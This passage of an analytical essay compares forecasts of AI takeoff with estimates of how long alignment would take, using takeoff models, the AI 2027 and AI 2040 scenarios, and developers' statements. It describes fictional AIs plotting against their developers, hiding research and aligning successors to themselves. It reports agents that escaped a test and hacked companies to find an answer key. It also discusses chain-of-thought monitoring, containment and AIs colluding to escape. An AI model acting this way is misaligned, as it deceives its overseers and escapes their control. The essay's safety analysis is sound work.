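| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast (April 2025) | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | Wide, according to its authors |
| Forethought (2025) | AI fully automates AI research | A set amount of further progress | About 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in under 1 year | About 20% chance of over 10 years' progress in under 1 year |
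| AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings (December 2025) | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 5 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 years |
| Lifland's own view (December 2025) | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 2 years | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years |
| Kokotajlo's own view (December 2025) | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 1½ years | – |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably within 14 months | 3 to 20 months, depending on the method |

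A dash means the row has only a central estimate. The last row measures the wait before takeoff gets fully under way, so it can't be compared directly with the others. Adding it to a two-year takeoff would also count some time twice, because the Automated Coder comes before the Superhuman AI Researcher.

### Objections to the models

The best-known critique, published by the blogger titotal in June 2025, is of the model that *AI 2027* used to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. That model extended a trend in AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. One version assumed that each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, an AI would reach any target within 50 months, whether it can manage one-second or one-hour tasks today. titotal objected that a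 forecast should depend more on what AI can do now, and that the curve fitted the historical data badly.

The forecasters accepted part of this. Their December 2025 model revises how AI speeds up research before it can do all the programming. The old version neglected diminishing returns and contained a bug, and correcting this part moved the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder about two years later. But they kept the accelerating curve. They argued that if AI will one day beat people at tasks of any length, its time horizon has to become infinite at some date, and steady doubling would never make it infinite.

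The choice can still move a forecast by several years. Kokotajlo found that steady doubling delayed his model's Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, or to 2030 if he used the faster doubling of recent years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the one number that controls this curve could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Its author suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to settle that number, and prefers direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research. Several of the November methods start from such measurements, so this criticism affects them less.

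If titotal is right, dangerous AI arrives later, and the gap shrinks as long as alignment research continues. It shrinks by less if that research depends on AI systems that can do it, since they would arrive later too. In the December model, a later start also slows takeoff. Raising the number that controls the curve from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthens the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four, mainly because computing power is growing more slowly by then. Kokotajlo isn't sure about this, and suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast because companies would have accumulated so many chips before it began.

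Another objection is that automated researchers would soon be waiting for experiments. A company could run a million copies of its best AI researcher, but if testing an idea takes thousands of chips for a month, most of the copies would have no chips to test their ideas on. The AI Futures Model accounts for this bottleneck, but its forecasters were very unsure how severe it is. Their 90% range for how much unlimited programming labour would speed up research runs from 2 to 201 times. Near the bottom of that range, automating all programming would give a speed-up only slightly larger than the one METR may already have found.

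The modellers reply that better research taste gets more from each experiment, and that a company with plenty of labour would choose research that needs less computing power. Lorica reports that METR's assessment found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which gives them some support. But a year is a fairly short period, and computing power should become a tighter bottleneck as labour becomes more plentiful relative to chips. The objection is therefore stronger against a one-year jump to superintelligence than against the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

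The effect of such a bottleneck on the gap depends on which danger marks its start. If the danger is AI that could take over, a slow takeoff delays the start and gives researchers more time with moderately capable AI helpers, so the gap is likely to be shorter. If the danger is AI that helps an amateur make a weapon, the start may come before takeoff and would hardly move. Slower progress would still delay the AI that could help with defences, so the gap would get longer. A chip shortage could also slow safety work, because alignment experiments need chips.

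The recent acceleration might also be temporary. In December 2025 Kokotajlo himself leaned towards thinking that the faster progress since 2024 was. Companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI by rewarding successful behaviour, but they had started from a small base and couldn't keep increasing the spending at the same rate. METR has since concluded that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the acceleration after October 2025, but the supporting evidence is redacted. If the pace does fall back, dangerous AI will come later than the November forecasts suggest, which would affect the gap in the same way as titotal's objection.

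### From the time available to the time needed

None of these models has an equation for alignment, so their results are the same whether alignment takes two years or fifty. The intervals can still help test a plan. Suppose alignment would take human researchers ten years without AI, and they start when takeoff does. For them to finish before superintelligence, AI would have to speed up their work by an average factor of ten in a one-year takeoff, five in a two-year takeoff and two in a five-year takeoff. That average includes the early months, when the AI is weakest.

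Cotra's estimates suggest that such averages are hard to reach. In her calculation, a tenfold boost to researchers' labour makes software improve only two to three times as fast, because experiments and harder problems limit the gain. If alignment research sped up by the same amount, a ten-year programme would take three to five years. That would fit within the five-year takeoff in Lifland's model but not within the two years he thought more likely. Alignment theory that needs few experiments could go faster if researchers found a way to check it.

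The deadline may also come well before superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave the world in an extremely bad position. This is their judgement about the field, not a result from their model. If they are right, researchers need good alignment methods before the strongest AI help becomes available, which by their forecast probably means in 2027.

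The takeoff models include deliberate delay only as an outside assumption, and the November forecasts assume there won't be much of it. The AI Futures Project's results for the 60-to-90-day rule show how much time such a policy would add, but not how much safety work anyone would finish in that time.

The AI Futures Model doesn't represent safety spending separately either. It divides a company's computing power in fixed shares between training, experiments and running AI programmers. Its settings do allow a rough estimate of how far a larger share for safety would slow other research. If a company gave alignment a fifth of its experimental computing power throughout a two-year takeoff, the contribution of computing power to its other research would fall by about 13%. The research as a whole would slow by less, because labour would be unaffected, and the takeoff would lengthen by less than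 four months. That delay looks worthwhile for the world, but it could use up the whole lead of a company whose nearest rival is only a few months behind.

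## Scenario exercises: from months in AI 2027 to a decade in AI 2040

A scenario in which people keep control of superintelligence has to include when researchers succeed at alignment and what lets them succeed by then, whereas a takeoff model can leave alignment out. The AI Futures Project has published two detailed scenarios with very different answers. In *AI 2027* (April 2025), researchers align a dangerous AI within months. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), governments give them about ten years.

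### The dates in AI 2027

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, each of which helps build the next. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, which some researchers suspect of working against them. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to keep using it, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to slow down, and people stay in control.

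| Date | System | Ability | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | Could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons | Unclear how deep its training goes |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Could hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection | Mostly aligned |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Programs better than any human | Misaligned, but not plotting |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Better than any human at AI research | Plots against the company |
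| November 2027 (race) | Agent-5 | Far beyond the best human AI researchers | Serves Agent-4 |
| By November 2027 (slowdown) | Safer-1 | Speeds up AI research 20-fold | Misaligned, but people can read its thoughts |
| January 2028 (slowdown) | Safer-2 | About as able as Agent-4 | Aligned |
| April 2028 (slowdown) | Safer-4 | Superintelligence | Aligned, though its developers can't be sure |

Agent-4 is the clearest starting point for measuring a loss-of-control gap, because it is the first system with both the goal of escaping human authority and a good chance of achieving it. Counting from September 2027, the gap lasts four months if it ends with Safer-2 and seven if it ends with an aligned superintelligence. Agent-2 might already have been able to survive on its own in January 2027, and counting from then would make the gap 12 or 15 months. Agent-1 could help with bioweapons more than two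 years before anyone builds Safer-2. Aligning Safer-2 would also do nothing about copies of earlier models in other hands, such as the copy of Agent-2 that China steals in February 2027 in the scenario.

Even the end date is less certain than it looks, because the narrator tells readers that Safer-4 is aligned but the people in the story never get confirmation. AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe, and some researchers beg for more time. If robust alignment requires well-founded confidence, OpenBrain arguably hasn't achieved it by April 2028 and is lucky that Safer-4 is aligned.

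The danger also continues after the gap closes. DeepCent's leaders suspect that their own AI is misaligned, but they choose an alignment method that won't slow them down, and it fails. By July 2028 their AI is secretly bargaining with Safer-4 over who will own outer space. It doesn't attack, because the American side is stronger. In both endings, people build no defences that could stop a hostile superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has disputed this assumption.

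### Why alignment takes only months in the story

In the race ending, Agent-4 tries to align its successor, Agent-5, to itself instead of to OpenBrain's written rules. It starts out knowing as little as people do about how an AI's goals work, but succeeds in about two months. In the story, Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 60 times as fast. Two months at that speed is equivalent to ten years of human thought per copy, or about three million researcher-years in total.

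At 60 times human speed, Agent-4 would take five months to do one of Soares's 25-year pieces of research. For Agent-4 to finish in two months, either the longest chain of steps that must be done in order would take people no more than ten years, or it must find a shorter route than people would.

Agent-4 also has an easier task than human researchers. It can try designs for Agent-5 that contain copies of itself. It avoids the question of what it values by giving Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. It can also trust its copies. OpenBrain has only about ten alignment researchers working on its secret models, and they can't rely on Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that merely looks good. They need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. AI 2027's account of Agent-4's success is therefore a guess about how fast alignment could go with a superhuman workforce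 whose work nobody has to check.

In the slowdown ending, people have to check the work, but it still takes only about three months. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, which contradict each other about their research. They discover that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability, the study of how an AI's internal workings produce its behaviour, and hidden the results. They shut it down and train Safer-1, a weaker system that has to reason in English. They also avoid rewarding it for thoughts that look nice, since that could teach it to hide the bad ones.

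Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see it plotting. The researchers repeatedly train an AI, read its thoughts to see which goals it has learned, and adjust the training method, until they eventually get Safer-2. Safer-2 can follow the reasoning of its more advanced successor, Safer-3, when people no longer can. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4.

AIs do most of the thinking and all of the programming. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in an appendix that hundreds of top researchers would need "many years" to do the same work without AI help. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, so if it sped up alignment equally, three months with its help would achieve as much as five years without it. The project also recruits hundreds of alignment researchers, and Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest in the appendix raising alignment's share of the computing budget from about 1% to 40%.

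Most of the speed comes from researchers being able to read the AI's reasoning. If its reasoning in English reveals its real goals, they can try a training method and soon find out whether it worked. If an AI can pursue a goal without writing it down, researchers have to judge it by its behaviour, which a plotting AI can fake. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". They wrote it by asking how humans could most plausibly remain in control after discovering Agent-4, so the alignment work had to finish before DeepCent won the race.

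Even three months is longer than OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent, which is two months when the slowdown begins. By December the two companies have equally capable AIs. OpenBrain stays competitive because the president shuts down the most advanced projects of five other American companies and has them sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share. Without that intervention, the same technical success would have come too late to matter much.

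Earlier exercises gave the leading developer more time. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of "nearcasts", which ask what people should do if transformative AI arrives soon in a world much like today's. His imaginary company has between six months and two years to reduce the risk of misalignment before a competitor is likely to deploy transformative AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States needs a large enough lead over China to use part of it for safety work. He thought a lead of one or two years would be far safer than a lead of one or two months.

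Aschenbrenner and Karnofsky were both describing the time a leader might have, and neither showed that alignment would fit into it. OpenBrain's two-month lead is at the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range and well below Karnofsky's. Amodei estimates that real American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months, which reaches only the lower part of Karnofsky's range.

### A ten-year delay and a five-year pause

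The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a way out of this race. *First look* (2026), from the news site Axios, reported that the delay would come partly from slowing research and making companies more open about it. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They move almost all AI chips into data centres that both countries can inspect, and set a shared limit on how capable AI may become. They raise the limit during the early 2030s, then hold it from about 2035, when AIs match top human experts, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

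Summaries of the plan describe the pause differently. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says that the countries pause in the mid-2030s and plan to spend the next "~10 years" solving alignment. That would take until about 2045, but he also says the handover of power to aligned AIs happens around 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe a cautious decade of work on alignment and other problems, while Semafor calls the plan a temporary pause of frontier AI research. The scenario's own dates fit a ten-year delay from 2030 to 2040, in which AI keeps improving for about five years and then pauses for about five.

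In the scenario, the gap starts by 2030, because somebody could build superintelligence then if the deal didn't prevent it. Alignment has become a science by 2038, and people trust it enough to proceed in 2040, so the implied gap is eight to ten years. Measuring from the start of the pause would give only three to five years, but it would leave out the years in which the deal was already preventing more dangerous AI.

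The countries pause at expert-level AI because they think they can still contain it. Alexander describes guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch each system and report anything suspicious to people. This lets researchers get useful work from AIs they don't fully trust, and use that work to make the AIs more trustworthy. Billions of AIs then work on alignment. Ideally, they replace today's neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove things about. Alexander doesn't expect the containment to work on a superintelligence, so the researchers have to finish before anyone builds one.

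He also says that superintelligence arrives soon after the handover in the scenario only for "narrative flow". Proving that a superintelligence will be safe is harder than proving that an expert-level AI will be. He thinks that if the AIs in charge said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long. The ten years are therefore not the authors' estimate of how long the whole problem takes.

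### What limits the length of the pause

*AI 2040* uses a date around 2040 largely because its authors doubt that the deal would last much longer. Alexander notes that the main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. In comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a team member gave about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040.

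If the risk were the same every year from 2029, it would be about 6% a year, and a deal meant to last 25 years would have only about a one-in-five chance of surviving that long. Real treaties don't fail at a constant rate, and this one might become more stable as verification improved. But the estimate explains why people who aren't sure that a decade is enough still hesitate to propose three decades.

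Hidden chips set another limit. AI 2040 estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. Alexander assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train a dangerous military AI. He reports the team's calculation that setting off a rapid takeoff this way would take somewhat more than a decade. In a comment, the team gives a secret project about a 10% chance of reaching expert-level AI undetected before 2040. Such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, and inspectors would make it hard to use legal AIs for its research.

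Those calculations depend on how much computing power a dangerous AI needs, which falls as chips and algorithms improve. Alexander warns that a system that needs a city-sized data centre today may eventually need only a university department's computers. Inspectors couldn't find every such computer, so neither country could be confident the other was complying. The plan tries to postpone this by slowing improvements in algorithms. Alexander expects it to become a serious problem within a few decades.

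A deal that collapses halfway may leave the world worse off than before. By then, companies would own far more chips (perhaps 10 to 100 times as many, Kokotajlo estimates) and could use them for a much faster takeoff. The plan therefore includes ways for each country to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. If that failed, researchers would have gained years to prepare but would have less time once takeoff began.

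### Kokotajlo's own estimates

In an interview from late July 2026, Kokotajlo gave estimates that don't depend on the plot of either scenario. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he is confident that three months is far too short to solve alignment and thinks it will probably take more than a year. He thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough with only human researchers, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, each as good as a human researcher and thinking 100 times as fast, could solve the problem in a few years.

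The interviewer asked why companies couldn't fix each failure as it appeared. One of OpenAI's models had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key, and OpenAI would presumably learn from the incident. Kokotajlo replied that the most dangerous failures may stay hidden, because a capable misaligned AI could behave well until it no longer needed to. He also expects that developers will have to pause several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to retrain a system with a different design. Four pauses of five months each, for example, would total 20 months.

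He also argued that hardly anything so difficult takes only three months. That argument is weaker, because past projects didn't have researchers who think 100 times as fast as people and can do 25 years of thinking in three months. The hidden failures and repeated stops are better reasons to expect a longer delay, because some of the time they add goes to training runs and human decisions, which faster thinking shortens less.

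Kokotajlo's estimate of a few years is much longer than the two months Agent-4 needs in *AI 2027*. At 100 times human speed, each AI would do 300 years of thinking in three years, while each copy of Agent-4 does ten years of thinking in its two months. Agent-4 is a better researcher than any human, which could explain some of the difference. Kokotajlo also wants a solution that people can rely on, whereas Agent-4 has to satisfy only itself. His view of how long human researchers would need on their own has changed little, since "many years" in *AI 2027* is compatible with more than a decade in the interview.

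Kokotajlo's few years also start only once the billion AIs are trustworthy. He gives no separate figure for how long it would take to align them, or at least to get honest research out of them. Plan A allows about six years between the deal and the pause, plus the early part of the pause. If building a trustworthy workforce took five years and using it took three, the total of eight years would fit the plan but leave only about three years to spare before 2040.

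Kokotajlo thinks people would probably solve alignment if they carried out Plan A very well, but he puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%. The plan allows the pause to continue if alignment isn't solved in time. The authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, although according to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate. Multiplying the original figures gives only a 4–17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe. Overall, Kokotajlo expects that people will not solve these problems in time.

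### What the two stories can test

Writing out a scenario can show whether a set of assumptions fits together. A two-month lead is too short for three months of alignment work, so Kokotajlo and colleagues had to give OpenBrain its competitors' computing power to make the slowdown ending work. The assumptions behind Plan A fit together better. If a hidden project needs more than a decade and a trustworthy AI workforce needs a few years, a deal lasting from 2029 to 2040 could be long enough. Readers who reject that conclusion can look for the assumption they would change.

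A scenario can't show how likely its events are. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 has to make mistakes that let researchers catch it, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that such an AI would not get caught. The committee then has to vote to slow down, which it does by 6 to 4. The AI's written thoughts have to be honest, the other American companies have to cooperate, and DeepCent has to stay behind. If each of these five steps had an independent 70% chance, all five would happen about 17% of the time.

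Plan A also mixes recommendations with predictions. It assumes that America makes wise choices, while other countries are meant to behave realistically. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, calls this "selective optimism", and Mowshowitz reports that many readers had trouble telling the recommendations from the predictions. The success of alignment by 2040 is a hope, although the authors tried to make it technically plausible.

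### Reactions that ask for less time or more

Much of the opposition to the delay comes from people who don't expect superintelligence soon, and Mowshowitz agrees that people with that view should reject the plan. They disagree with AI 2040 about when the gap starts, and their objections provide little evidence about how long alignment takes. Others, such as the economist Maxwell Tabarrok, object to slowing AI before a problem has been proven.

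One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that a world with millions of expert-level AIs would lose control of them within a few years, whatever the inspectors did. If so, the pause comes too late, because AI is already dangerous at the level where it stops improving. The team replied that legal research would be transparent and secret research would have very few chips. This addresses the risk that somebody will build superintelligence, but not fully the risk that the expert-level AIs will cooperate to escape, which depends on whether the containment works.

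Another reader took this objection to imply that alignment would need three years instead of 14, and cited Agent-4's two months of work on Agent-5 in support. But Agent-4 is fictional. Its success in *AI 2027* shows how one set of assumptions could lead to quick alignment, but is not evidence that those assumptions are true.

Several people close to the project want more time. Ngo would prefer a slower handover to AIs than the scenario shows, and Mowshowitz writes that he and the authors would too. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor favoured either a near-total shutdown lasting more than 25 years, which the authors call Plan S, or tight limits on chip supply. The contributor guessed that such limits could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if algorithms kept improving. The authors consider Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than their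 own, but worry that it would be less stable.

Another commenter thought people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and wanted to use a long pause to make humans more intelligent first. The team replied that raising the whole population's intelligence that much would almost certainly take more than 30 years, and probably more than 60. The team's own odds on the deal imply that a pause that long would be very unlikely to hold.

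Mowshowitz agrees with critics that the case for Plan A requires alignment to be hard enough to need the delay, but easy enough to finish before the deal collapses. If alignment takes a few months, the leading companies could perhaps finish it within their existing leads. If it takes 40 years even with AI help, an 11-year deal mostly postpones the danger. Kokotajlo's estimate of a few years with a trustworthy AI workforce falls between these, but he is unsure of it. The plan works as written only if he is roughly right.

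## What AI developers have said about the time they need

AI companies can study models and safety results that outside forecasters like Kokotajlo can't see. Their executives have published several forecasts of when AI will become very powerful and a few target dates for making it safe. Where a company has given both, the difference implies an estimate of the gap between powerful AI and safe AI.

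### OpenAI's four-year goal

The most explicit safety deadline dates from July 2023, when OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike led the team. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as able as a human one, then run it on a very large amount of computing power. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

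OpenAI also thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade. If it arrived in December 2029 and the team met its deadline, the gap would be about minus two and a half years, meaning the solution would come first. OpenAI's definition of success included convincing other machine-learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

The team lasted ten months, until Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that month that the team never received the promised 20%.

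OpenAI ended the programme so early that it provides little evidence of how long alignment takes, but the decision shows how easily a company can abandon a safety deadline. Anyone who had used the July 2027 deadline to estimate the gap would have needed a new estimate within a year, even though the technical problem had not changed.

### Two statements from April 2025

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also wrote that Anthropic's goal for 2027 was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model. The two dates imply a gap of zero to one year.

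Reaching that goal would fall well short of robust alignment. A method that finds 18 of 20 serious flaws has detected most of them, but developers still have to repair those 18, and they don't know about the other two. Amodei gave a longer estimate for a more demanding standard. He would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. That means 2030 to 2035, or roughly three to nine years after his date for powerful AI. His essay therefore supports a gap of either less than a year or most of a decade, depending on the standard.

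That month Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues. They found it plausible that by 2030 AI would match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They gave no date for alignment. Because there might be little time, they concentrated on safety measures that developers could add to current training methods at short notice.

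Their plan relies on what they call approximate continuity, the assumption that AI's ability won't suddenly jump while computing power and research effort rise gradually. If they are right, developers can test safety methods on each generation of models and find most new problems while those problems are still small.

Shah and colleagues accept that progress could still be very fast in calendar time, because AI may speed up the research itself. For example, ability might rise in ten small steps, each of which takes developers a month to check. If a step takes three months, they can finish each check before the next step. If AI cuts each step to a week, progress is just as smooth, but the ten steps take ten weeks and the checks take ten months. Smooth progress therefore makes safety work easier but doesn't guarantee that it will keep up.

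### Amodei's change of position in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. He thought that during 2026 Anthropic could feasibly train its model, Claude, to almost never act against the spirit of its constitution, a document describing how the company wants Claude to behave. He called it untenable to stop AI development or even slow it substantially.

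If these dates are right, alignment would come first. But the goal covered only one company's models, with the abilities they would have in 2026, and more capable successors may not behave as well.

That summer, the AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test also attacked another company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the attack shook OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against new abilities. The gap he described ends when defences are robust, but he didn't say how long that would take.

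Anthropic's public position changed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was pausing some work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its precautions made a slowdown unnecessary. By early September, Anthropic had also announced temporary changes of pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the world needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

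In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published later that month, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

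He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. If the botnet marks the critical level, models could reach it between March and September 2027, and the extra time would end between March 2028 and September 2029. This implies a gap of one to two years, although a greatly reduced risk may still not be small.

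Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023. He said the models of that time couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the work goes much faster once researchers have capable models to experiment on. But if Soares is right that the most important work is slow theory that has to be done in sequence, the years before 2026 were just as useful for it, and the field has already lost many of them.

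### OpenAI's date for automated research

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it was making strong progress towards its next capability target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would work on both AI capabilities and alignment under human supervision. The company had just met its previous target, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction.

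OpenAI gives no date for safety alongside the target. It admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, while keeping those successors aligned. It says it can't assume that safety will keep pace with capabilities, and promises to slow down or stop if it can't make a system safe enough.

OpenAI's hopes for alignment also depend partly on the same automated researcher. If that system arrives on time and alignment takes two more years with its help, researchers would finish in March 2030. By then the system would also have spent two years making AI more capable, unless OpenAI did not use it for that work.

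Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a gloomier account the same day. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly continue "at maximum speed for much longer". He thinks the central difficulty is that an AI may not apply the values it learned in training to unfamiliar situations. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of when an AI will do so, and he doubts they can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

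Without a theory, developers have to check what their models do. OpenAI has mainly monitored the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. The company avoids training the model on that text, so that the model is less likely to learn to hide things there. But Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at controlling their reasoning and at solving problems without writing out the steps.

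He hopes to repair the method or combine it with monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. His essay suggests that, until then, the end of the gap may be moving later, because a method developers rely on is failing as models improve. That failure also makes the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* look less likely, since the researchers in that story succeed by reading an AI's thoughts.

In November Pachocki proposed a milestone for safety, again without a date. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers should track how well their models predict text, using a measure called log-perplexity, where a lower figure means better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at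 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks a rush of fundamental advances in this kind of training could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

He wants developers to agree on a limit they won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out the practical difficulty that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's, so they get a lower score per piece without being more capable.

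A milestone is more useful than a date in that developers can't reach it just by waiting. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider the limit worthwhile but weaker than other ways to slow development, partly because companies could game the measure. The proposal also doesn't indicate whether the milestone is six months or six years away.

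### The delay to Anthropic's next model

Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November. According to the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it could meet at the time. It therefore postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January so that it could improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei would extend the delay if necessary.

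Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead over another American company, and between about an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese ones. Amodei's "very substantial" is fair as a description of how much of its lead a company might give up. But this comparison doesn't show how much safety work the company can finish in that time, and his essay doesn't estimate how much less dangerous the model will be in January than it would have been in November.

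Some readers doubted that the delay set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the winter on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Amodei had announced the pause so publicly that somebody would probably expose it if it were fake. A third said that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. If so, the transfer could matter more than the delay, since it would continue after January.

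### The forecasts side by side

| Statement | Capability forecast | Safety forecast or target | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Superintelligence possible this decade | Core alignment problems solved by July 2027 | About −2½ years if superintelligence arrives in December 2029 |
| Amodei, April 2025 | "Country of geniuses" as soon as 2026 or 2027 | Interpretability detects most model problems by 2027 | 0 to 1 year |
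| Amodei, April 2025 | As above | Interpretability reliably diagnoses very advanced AI by 2030–35 | About 3 to 9 years |
| Google DeepMind, April 2025 | AI at the level of the top 1% of adults plausible by 2030 | No date | – |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may build its successor alone by 2027 or early 2028 | Claude almost never acts against its constitution by the end of 2026 | −1 to 0 years |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | No date | – |
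| Amodei, September 2026 | Agents might take over the internet by March–September 2027 | An extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk | 1 to 2 years |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | Rush of pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027 | Monitoring milestone, no date | – |

A dash means the statement gives no safety date, so the gap can't be calculated. None of these companies published the gaps in the last column, and each row uses its own standard of safety. Amodei's two lowest figures, for example, depend on targets that a company could meet while its models were still dangerous.

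His estimate of the gap rose from zero or less in January to a year or two in September. Part of the change is because the January target concerned Claude's everyday behaviour, while the September estimate concerned catastrophe. The rest probably reflects the faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face, the two reasons he gave for wanting to slow down.

### How six weeks become two or three days

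Lifland put the six-week delay into the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Most of it disappears because pretraining is only part of the company's research. During the delay, Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas with their best existing model, and they can use the idle chips for experiments or to train their current models further. When pretraining starts in January, it will include whatever they have learned since November. The company mainly loses the extra help the new model would have given if it had been ready six weeks earlier.

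That loss can be small. In an invented example, a new model makes research 7% faster than the old one, so a company that works with the old model for 42 more days loses 7% of 42 days' research, or about three days. If the new model made research 50% faster, the company would lose 21 days of research at the old speed, which the new model could make up in 14 days.

The result therefore depends on how much better the delayed model would be. Judging by Pachocki's figures, pretraining at OpenAI appears to have improved unusually fast recently. If Anthropic's next model is a similarly large step, the delay could set the company back by more than two or three days, but still by less than six weeks unless other research stopped too.

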